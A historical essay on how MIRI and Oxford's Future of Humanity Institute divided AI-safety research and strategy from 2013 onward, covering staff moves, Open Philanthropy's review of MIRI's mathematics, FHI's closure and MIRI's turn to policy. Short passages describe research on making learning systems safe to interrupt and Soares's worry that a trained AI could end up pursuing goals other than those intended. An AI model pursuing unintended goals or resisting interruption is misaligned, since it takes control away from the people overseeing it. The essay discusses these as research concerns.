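Shulman could work with Oxford without moving. He, Armstrong and Bostrom wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper about competition between AI projects that can work faster if they take less care over safety. According to Sandberg, their model showed that a winner-take-all contest might push the projects to rush. The paper applies mathematics to a strategic question, so it doesn't clearly belong to either side of the division of labor.

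### Technical researchers at Oxford

Dewey, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, took a technical job at FHI in 2012, moving in the opposite direction from the supposed pattern. He probably had no similar offer from the Singularity Institute, because it still lacked the money for a Friendly AI team. His move shows that Oxford could pay at least one person to do this kind of research before Berkeley could.

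Armstrong has a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford and stayed there. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a volunteer-made chronology, dates his appointment at FHI to September 2011, though FHI had already published his report on utility indifference in 2010. MIRI still listed him as a research associate on a copy of its team page from December 2024, months after FHI had closed. By then he had also co-founded the company Aligned AI. The page does not show when his association with MIRI began.

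Shortly after becoming MIRI's director in June 2015, Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. When asked where donors should send their money if MIRI did not exist, Soares said he would worry about how few people were working on the "object level problems", meaning the technical problems themselves. He named two people outside MIRI who would still be working on them, Armstrong and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell.

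In another answer, Soares said that as far as he knew, nobody outside MIRI was working toward a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. The two answers are compatible if MIRI specialized in one part of the technical problem and Oxford worked on others. AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organizations in AI safety, lists ambitious value learning as a research agenda of Armstrong and FHI. The aim is roughly for an AI to learn what people value well enough to act on it. MIRI's agenda also included values but concentrated on reliable design.

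Ryan Carey, who had trained as a doctor, also went from Berkeley to Oxford. According to his CSER staff profile, *Ryan Carey*, he worked at MIRI and then at FHI, where he studied how to align advanced machine learning systems with human values. The profile has no dates, so his move may have come well after 2015. Even so, he was a technical researcher who left the institute that was supposed to specialize in technical research.

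FHI also continued to recruit technical people and did not leave mathematicians to MIRI. In December 2015 it advertised four postdoctoral positions and invited applications from computer scientists and mathematicians, as well as economists, philosophers and people with a background in technology policy (Conn, 2015, *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*).

Formal qualifications may explain some of the hiring better than any division of research does. Sandberg recalls that FHI's hiring panels in its early years included members of other faculties, and that some hires had to be able to produce work those members could understand. A mathematician or philosopher with a doctorate was presumably easier to appoint than someone who had learned the subject in online discussions. MIRI had no such panels and could employ Yudkowsky, who had no degree. However, Sandberg does not say this about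 Armstrong, Dewey or Beckstead, so it is only a possible explanation.

### The commissioning of *Smarter Than Us*

MIRI also paid for work from Oxford without hiring anyone. It commissioned Armstrong, a mathematician whom FHI employed for technical research, to write *Smarter Than Us*, a short book for general readers about the danger from advanced AI. MIRI published the book in early 2014, although it had announced the year before that it would do much less outreach.

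This looks inconsistent, because an introductory book is the kind of easily bought exposition whose value Muehlhauser had doubted in 2013. It is unclear when MIRI commissioned the book, so it may have been left over from earlier plans. Either way, MIRI was still spending money on exposition after deciding it was a low priority.

The commission also shows that an author's employer is a poor guide to who was behind a piece of work. An FHI researcher wrote *Smarter Than Us* and MIRI published it, so which organization gets credit depends on whether one counts by author or by publisher. If Oxford was better placed to do outreach, as MIRI believed, paying an Oxford researcher to write the book was a sensible way to use that advantage. But MIRI did not leave it to FHI to decide whether to do the work.

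Soares told the forum that donors sometimes called MIRI to ask who in the field most needed money, and that in 2014 MIRI had sent a number of them to FHI, which had "much more of a funding gap". In September 2014, according to Timelines Wiki, Dewey appealed for donations to FHI on LessWrong, which had long been the Singularity Institute's main community.

This was more practical help than the two institutes' published plans suggest. MIRI was willing to give up donations so that FHI could do more, although it accepted earmarked money for AI Impacts at about the same time. However, Soares said MIRI made the referrals because FHI was short of money, and he did not mention strategic research. By his account, MIRI was trying to support the whole field, which it could have done even if the institutes had not divided the work.

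### Grace and Christiano

Grace's career also didn't fit the division of labor. She collected data on how fast algorithms improve and then worked on AI Impacts, so MIRI was still supporting forecasting after it had chosen to concentrate on mathematics. Her background might have suggested she would join the mathematical work, since MIRI described her on its team page as "sometimes a PhD student in logic, computation, and methodology" at Carnegie Mellon University.

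Her later work connected her with Oxford. Sandberg includes her 2017 survey of AI researchers in his account of FHI's achievements, and Timelines Wiki describes Grace and two of her co-authors as affiliated with FHI. Neither makes clear whether FHI employed her. She continued the forecasting she had been doing in Berkeley rather than handing it over to Oxford, and she collaborated with people at FHI, whose own researchers had run the earlier survey.

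Christiano was Muehlhauser's main example of how technical research could produce strategists, but he was still contributing to MIRI's mathematics at the end of 2013. His best-known later work was also technical. AI Watch links him and the AI company OpenAI with iterated amplification, a proposal for training an AI in repeated steps. At each step, a person uses several copies of the current AI to answer questions too hard for the person alone. The developers then train a new AI to give the same answers and repeat the process with it.

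Christiano's case partly supports Muehlhauser's argument. A technical problem led him to strategy, but he kept doing technical research, and knowing about strategy presumably helped him choose technical problems. He is therefore a poor example of specialization, either by people or by institutes.

### Changing tasks without moving

Yudkowsky moved from the economics of an intelligence explosion to the paper on tiling agents almost exactly when MIRI announced its new direction. He may have thought of the two as parts of one program, since he presented both as open problems in Friendly AI.

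Two years later MIRI changed its director. On May 6, 2015, Muehlhauser announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he would take a research position at GiveWell on June 1, giving his passion for research as the reason. When the board asked him to become director in 2011, he had been reluctant to give up a research post but had wanted to do what was best for the institute. He expected to remain a donor and a close adviser, and repeated this in the *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015). There is no sign that he was leaving over a disagreement about mathematics.

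His successor came from the technical program. In *Introductions* (2015), Soares wrote that he had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and received a job offer soon afterward. Over the following year he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as lead author. Six were for MIRI's technical agenda. He became director on June 1, 2015, with the unanimous support of the board.

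Soares's appointment as director confirmed how important mathematics had become at MIRI, but it also took one of its most productive researchers away from mathematics. He told the forum that he would think "lots less about specific math problems" and much more about global coordination and working with academics. He expected MIRI to differ from Muehlhauser's mainly in having closer contact with mainstream academia, though he thought Muehlhauser would probably have moved in that direction too. Any researcher who becomes a director has less time for research, so the shift in his work was not a change in MIRI's policy on strategy. But Soares did not propose to leave global coordination, which is a strategic subject, to the Future of Humanity Institute.

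Asked which work on reducing existential risk was most neglected, Soares, MIRI's new director, chose policy and international coordination. He thought people needed to make sure that the AI that got built was safe, and that this would be much harder during an international arms race. A year earlier, MIRI had said it would leave most strategic research to FHI. FHI had done some policy work by the time Soares answered, including a September 2014 brief on unprecedented technological risks by Beckstead and several colleagues, but he evidently thought the field needed much more strategic work.

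He also had to defend MIRI's choice of mathematics on strategic grounds. A questioner he called Wei, presumably Wei Dai, asked how he knew that MIRI's research would not turn out to be irrelevant or help someone build an unfriendly AI. Dai had raised the worry about unfriendly AI with Muehlhauser in 2013 and had not gotten much of an answer.

Soares conceded more than Muehlhauser had. He thought a good theory of logical uncertainty, one of MIRI's six research topics, would quite likely make advanced AI arrive sooner. He accepted this because he saw only two ways for things to go well: someone could build a safe AI from the ground up, or countries could coordinate on a very large scale. He thought the first was slightly more promising. He would rather have ten years and systems built on solid theory than twenty years and systems built with "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

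Soares's argument depends heavily on his pessimism. He believed that without this kind of research almost every path led to an unfriendly AI, so speeding things up would mostly bring forward disasters that were going to happen anyway. Someone who gave humanity an even chance without MIRI's mathematics would consider losing ten years much worse, because people could use that time to improve their odds in other ways. Soares used the figures of ten and twenty years to illustrate the argument, not to estimate the research's effect. He answered Dai's objection directly, but his answer rested on a strategic judgment that mathematics could not settle.

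### From both institutes to a funder

By 2017 Beckstead, Muehlhauser and Dewey had all gone to work for Open Philanthropy, which began as a project within GiveWell. Among the people in the table, this move was more common than any move between Berkeley and Oxford.

Beckstead was the first to change roles. Timelines Wiki lists him as an FHI research fellow from June 2013 to November 2014. These dates have no firmer source, but they fit with Muehlhauser's reference to him as someone at FHI in September 2013 and with FHI's list of participants for its July 2014 workshop. Muehlhauser had thought him one of the few people who could write up the insiders' unpublished ideas. FHI lost him within months of MIRI's announcement that it would leave most strategic research to FHI.

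Muehlhauser followed in 2015. He announced that he was joining GiveWell, while Open Philanthropy later wrote in his biography that he had joined it that year. Both descriptions are reasonable because the two organizations had not yet separated. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had refused to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012. By the time Muehlhauser joined, Steinhardt and Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's research alongside Karnofsky in 2013, were scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy.

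He also continued one of the strategic projects he had planned for MIRI, answering intelligent critics in writing. In an early report on AI risk, Open Philanthropy recommended his collection of objections to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and replies to them, and noted that he had not produced it as part of his job at GiveWell. He later led grant-making on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By August 2026 he was managing director for AI governance and international policy there, according to its staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*.

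The same early report estimated that MIRI and FHI each had an annual budget of about $1 million, so one person's departure could noticeably change what an institute worked on. The report also noted that the use of advanced AI as a weapon or for social control was not a major focus of either institute. Amodei had suggested that AI's possible effects on relations between countries, including nuclear deterrence, might be among the most serious and least studied risks. Open Philanthropy thought such dangers might matter as much as losing control of an AI. So dividing technical research from strategy had not ensured that someone covered every important strategic question.

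Dewey, whom FHI had hired as a technical researcher, was the program officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on advanced AI by 2017, though the date he joined is unconfirmed. His job covered two kinds of risk, which he distinguished in a talk that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Misalignment risks concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks concern how governments and other powerful actors will respond to advanced AI.

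## After 2015: the roles blur and then reverse

### Strategy and technical research at Oxford

FHI won funding for a center dedicated to AI strategy about a year after MIRI said it would leave most such research to Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), FHI and CSER were to receive £1 million from the Future of Life Institute, which got the money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. In *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, Kumar (2016) put the sum at $1.5 million and described a joint Oxford-Cambridge center that would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to adopt. The center opened in 2016.

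This matched the role MIRI had in mind for FHI, but the university connected FHI's growth with the success of *Superintelligence*, and Sandberg also says a large rise in the institute's income began with the book. FHI therefore had a good reason to expand its work on strategy regardless of what MIRI did.

The grant also covered technical research. In the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said he wanted computer scientists and mathematicians to work alongside philosophers and policy analysts. FHI built a technical group, whose members began publishing regularly at AI conferences, partly because many AI researchers doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. They studied how to make a learning system safe to interrupt, how a program could infer people's values from their behavior, and how a person could block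 a system's dangerous actions while it was still learning.

Much of this was closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's mathematics was. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough writes that FHI's researchers were among the first to run experiments on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. One of them, Jan Leike, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward the answers people prefer. He did that after leaving FHI, so it was a success for the institute's recruiting more than for its research.

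Eric Drexler, another FHI researcher, questioned the premise of MIRI's mathematics in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people would often have little need for an AI that acts like an agent with its own goals, because they could get most of the benefits from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task. This resembles Karnofsky's 2012 argument for "tool" AI. If Drexler was right, a theory of how an ideal agent should reason would matter less than MIRI thought.

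FHI's work on strategy grew faster than its technical work. Its researchers had concluded that a technical solution might not be enough, because someone would still have to make sure that companies and governments used it. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to set up the Governance of AI Program, which became the institute's largest team. Its members wrote about China's AI capabilities, the lessons of early attempts to control nuclear weapons, and a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would share any extraordinarily large profits.

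Open Philanthropy paid for much of FHI's expansion, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

### The 2016 review of MIRI's mathematics

In 2016 Open Philanthropy set up a detailed review of MIRI's mathematics to decide how much money to give MIRI. The decision rested mainly with Karnofsky and with Beckstead and Dewey, who had both worked at FHI. Their technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher at Google.

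MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Two of the advisers read each of the four that MIRI had written up, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth, logical induction, was not yet a paper, so Dewey and Christiano judged it from a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer. The advisers and the three decision-makers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

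Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein's paper with Ramana Kumar on the proof-checking logic HOL. The paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

The advisers also doubted that the work was relevant. Some thought solutions to MIRI's problems could be useful but would be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was the most important case to get right, because deep learning is behind the most capable AI systems built since then.

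Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It remained unsure of its own judgment, since few people were qualified to assess such unusual work, and it wanted some researchers to keep looking for ways standard approaches could go wrong. The grant also partly rewarded MIRI for describing the problem of AI's values early on and for the time its staff had spent on the review.

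The review is limited evidence about MIRI's 2013 choice, for two reasons. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and wanted to avoid papers Christiano might have helped write, so nobody reviewed the probabilistic logic of 2012 or the paper on cooperating programs. Several of those involved had also already argued with MIRI about its research. Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei were the three visitors of October 2013, and they had much the same doubts in 2016 as they had then. The outside academics' reviews are better evidence, because the academics were less likely to have taken a side.

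MIRI (2016) replied that most of the criticisms were either reasonable or reflected disagreements that would take a longer conversation to resolve. Its main defense was that two of the papers the reviewers had thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction. MIRI suggested that the reviewers hadn't foreseen this either because it had explained the papers badly or because their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

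This is a fair defense of the papers, but it undermines MIRI's 2013 argument that academics could appreciate its mathematics without sharing its views about AI. Before the reviews came in, MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had long discussions with its staff.

Open Philanthropy then changed its mind because of a single new review and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had refused the year before. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive assessment of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of MIRI's research overall, but now thought there was a better case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely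 valuable".

One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a research program will succeed, but better evidence that it is worth a bet, which was all Open Philanthropy claimed. The disagreement continued after the grant. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) called this kind of research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

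### Engineering in private, 2017–2020

By the time it received the larger grant, MIRI was already moving away from the mathematics that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. In May 2016 it had announced a second agenda, on machine learning. In 2017 it began a different program that relied much more on programming, which became its main focus until 2020.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that the new program had the same purpose as the old one, which he called "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. As a child he was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20 he could think about it clearly because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

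Soares thought people were still confused in this way about advanced AI. A program for playing Go reasons only about a Go board, so it seems safe to say that it will not take over the world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world would mean for a program. Hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world while believing in forest spirits, so an accurate picture of physics can't be the test.

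He cited evolution as a reason to worry about building AI without clearer concepts. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want other things and use birth control. Developers who train a powerful AI by trial and error might likewise get a system with goals other than the ones they trained it for. MIRI therefore hoped to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the standard method of improving a neural network through many small adjustments.

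Soares gave few details of the research. Fallenstein had started its predecessor about three years earlier. The researchers now built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, so good engineers could contribute, whereas the older research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI had argued in 2013 that mathematicians were easier to engage than strategists, but five years later it found that mathematicians were also scarce.

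MIRI also decided not to publish new results by default. This may have been sensible if the results could help someone build dangerous AI, which was Dai's worry in 2013. But it meant outsiders could no longer take an interest in new results and check them, which was the main benefit MIRI had expected from mathematics. Soares admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations. He also reported solving the original version of the tiling agents problem, which includes the Löbian obstacle, and said a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

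Anna Salamon, who now sat on MIRI's board, supported the program. She said MIRI's efforts "would strike me as mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion, but that with it they looked like a direct attempt at the most important problem. She also said MIRI mostly left politics and outreach "to others". The division of labor was therefore still recognizable at MIRI in 2018, although Salamon did not mention Oxford or strategic research.

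Soares's example of successful deconfusion was an Oxford book, *Superintelligence*. He wrote that even serious thinkers said confused things about the risks of AI in 1998, but now a 14-year-old could simply read the book. MIRI would have counted much of it as exposition or strategy, which the institute had given less priority in 2013. That makes it an odd example for explaining why MIRI concentrates on technical research, and it suggests that good exposition can also reduce confusion.

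The program did not grow as planned. MIRI had hoped to hire ten new researchers in 2018 and 2019, but had gained two by its 2018 fundraiser. In December 2020 Soares announced that the effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing mainly on it. MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas were wrong or MIRI had given up too early.

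Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans, continued some of its research on a smaller scale, and wrote up many of its background views. Dai and Muehlhauser had both wanted this kind of writing in 2013, but it became a main activity only after MIRI lost confidence in its technical program.

### FHI's conflict with Oxford

Being part of Oxford gave FHI prestige, but FHI had always had less freedom than MIRI, and by 2020 the university's restrictions were making it hard for FHI to operate.

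That year the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI couldn't spend much of its £13.3 million grant, and it gradually lost its lead researchers and many of its junior ones. Its staff complained of endless paperwork and joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI also missed the chance to expand a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, because the university could not easily accept the money a donor had offered.

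Ough also found evidence for the other side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI before helping to found CSER, thought FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff irritated the university in small ways, such as traveling without risk assessments, and Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. In his August 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the institute's program for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of faculty relations. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt.

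Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said the faculty cared about frequently cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. Sandberg had described the same pressure in the institute's early years. It continued after FHI became rich and famous, and the mismatch got worse as FHI grew to have more staff than the faculty that was supposed to manage it.

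FHI's governance researchers left in 2021 and set up an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says they left to escape the faculty's restrictions. FHI lost its largest team and much of its work on AI strategy three years before it closed.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. He did so because he had learned that someone else was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

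Senior staff tried to save the institute. They considered moving it to another department, handing its management to a chief executive, or leaving Oxford altogether, but many were reluctant to give up the university's name. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Bostrom said the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. In its public statement, the university said only that it regularly reviews how best to organize its research.

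The blame is hard to divide exactly because the faculty's chair declined to comment and most of the detailed accounts come from FHI's side. Bureaucracy is probably not a full explanation, since the Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on large questions about the future, was in the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and misjudged how its messages would come across.

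### MIRI puts policy first

MIRI changed direction before FHI closed. In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, wrote that the institute had adopted three objectives in 2023: policy, communications and research. Research would probably get a lower priority than the other two.

MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people until humanity understood it far better and could keep it out of the wrong hands. If they would not agree yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI's communications work would support this by making it more normal to talk about human extinction from AI.

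The reasons were very different from those of 2013.

| Subject | MIRI in 2013 | MIRI in its 2024 update |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | MIRI had a comparative advantage, and mathematicians would take an interest | Very unlikely to succeed in time |
| Outreach | FHI and CSER had more prestige, and more outreach by MIRI would achieve little | The public and policymakers had reacted better than MIRI expected |
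| Strategy and policy | Good strategic research was hard to buy | An international halt was unlikely, but every other plan looked worse |
| Arrival of advanced AI | Nobody could be confident of a date | Might be only a few years away |

The last row explains much of the change. In a fall 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take for artificial general intelligence to arrive. The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled upward by one answer of 52 years. A mathematical theory that might take decades is worth much less to someone who expects to have nine years. Expecting AGI that soon is also a reason to want a halt, which would give researchers more time.

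MIRI became more hopeful about outreach because of the public's response to AI in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the magazine's most-visited web page for a week, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and Bourgon took part in a forum at the US Senate. These events were good evidence that people would listen to MIRI without a university's name behind it, but much weaker evidence that governments would agree to stop. MIRI thought its policy work "very unlikely to save us".

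Comparative advantage was missing from the main argument, although it had been central in 2013. MIRI argued that policy now mattered more, without claiming to be better at it than other groups. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, argued against the decision in a note that MIRI published with the update, on the grounds that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted technical work that could help regulators, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether companies met them.

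A reader of the update made a similar point about the staff, saying that MIRI had presumably recruited people for their technical knowledge and their belief that they could solve the problem, and that policy work might need quite different skills. In 2013 MIRI had matched its plans to the people it had, especially Yudkowsky, but now its plans had changed more than its staff.

FHI's difficulties were not among MIRI's reasons for changing its priorities. GovAI had been independent of FHI for two years by then, so work on AI policy did not depend on FHI's survival. MIRI's new role also differed from FHI's old one, because FHI had mostly studied what governments might do and advised them, while MIRI had decided what they should do and wanted them to do it.

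### Strategy research at MIRI again

MIRI never entirely stopped supporting strategic research. After 2015 it remained the legal recipient of money given to AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy gave the project $100,000 over two years through MIRI to study strategic questions about advanced AI, renewing a grant from December 2016.

After the turn to policy, MIRI made such work part of its own plans and set up a Technical Governance Team, which works on the technical side of regulation and international agreements. This is close to what Thiergart had asked for, and it falls on both sides of the old division between technical research and strategy. For example, checking whether a country is secretly training a powerful AI requires knowledge of both computer chips and diplomacy.

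In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that nobody should build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. In 2013 MIRI had expected a book from Oxford to do much of the explaining.

MIRI's work in December 2025 included an estimate of how fast AI algorithms are improving, a question it had first commissioned Grace to study in 2013. At that time the answer mattered mainly because it might show how quickly an AI could improve itself. It now also affects whether a halt could last. As an invented example, suppose an agreement bans training runs that use more than 1,000 units of computing power, the amount needed to build a dangerous system. If better algorithms halve that amount every year, a project could build the system legally with 125 units after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering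 the limit or restrict research on algorithms as well, so an institute that wants a halt would need to do forecasting.

### Who does FHI's work now?

No single organization has replaced FHI. GovAI is its most direct successor in AI strategy, and Sandberg describes a wider network of think tanks and research institutes that now study how to govern AI. When Dafoe started his program, the field's main institutional foothold was at FHI.

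Cambridge has CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Leverhulme Centre began with a ten-year grant of just over $15 million and, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced, a branch at Oxford under Bostrom. Toby Ord works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and Drexler continues to work on AI governance and strategy. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Other former staff went to AI companies and government agencies. FHI's strategists, who used to discuss their ideas in one building, are now spread across organizations with quite different interests.

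FHI pioneered surveys of AI experts, and AI Impacts is its main successor in that work. MIRI supported AI Impacts from early on, so Ough gives Oxford too much of the credit by presenting the project as an offshoot of FHI that Grace began with Owain Evans and others there. AI Impacts continued its surveys after FHI's own forecasting ended.

### What the people involved say now

Former staff have said more about how the institutes ended up than about the 2013 decision. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, as the university's restrictions increased. At a gathering in an Oxford pub after the closure, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace FHI, and that perhaps this was all right. Neither was talking about whether FHI should have been MIRI's partner in strategy.

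In the 2016 review, Beckstead and Dewey came closest among former FHI staff to judging the 2013 choice. They doubted that MIRI's mathematics would do much to reduce the danger, but thought it different enough from other research to deserve some money. Salamon, from the Singularity Institute's side, still thought in 2018 that the work was aimed at the right problem.

MIRI is now gloomier about the results than either of them was. In its 2024 update, it wrote that the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". Yudkowsky and Soares went further. They thought people should not try to solve the technical problem until they had found ways to make themselves smarter.

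MIRI did not call its 2013 decision a mistake, and its reasons for the reversal don't show that it was one. In 2013 ChatGPT had not yet alarmed the public, and few politicians would have attended a meeting about human extinction from AI. A campaign for an international halt would probably have failed. But MIRI could instead have done more strategic research, which did not depend on public concern. That might have left it better prepared when governments began to listen.
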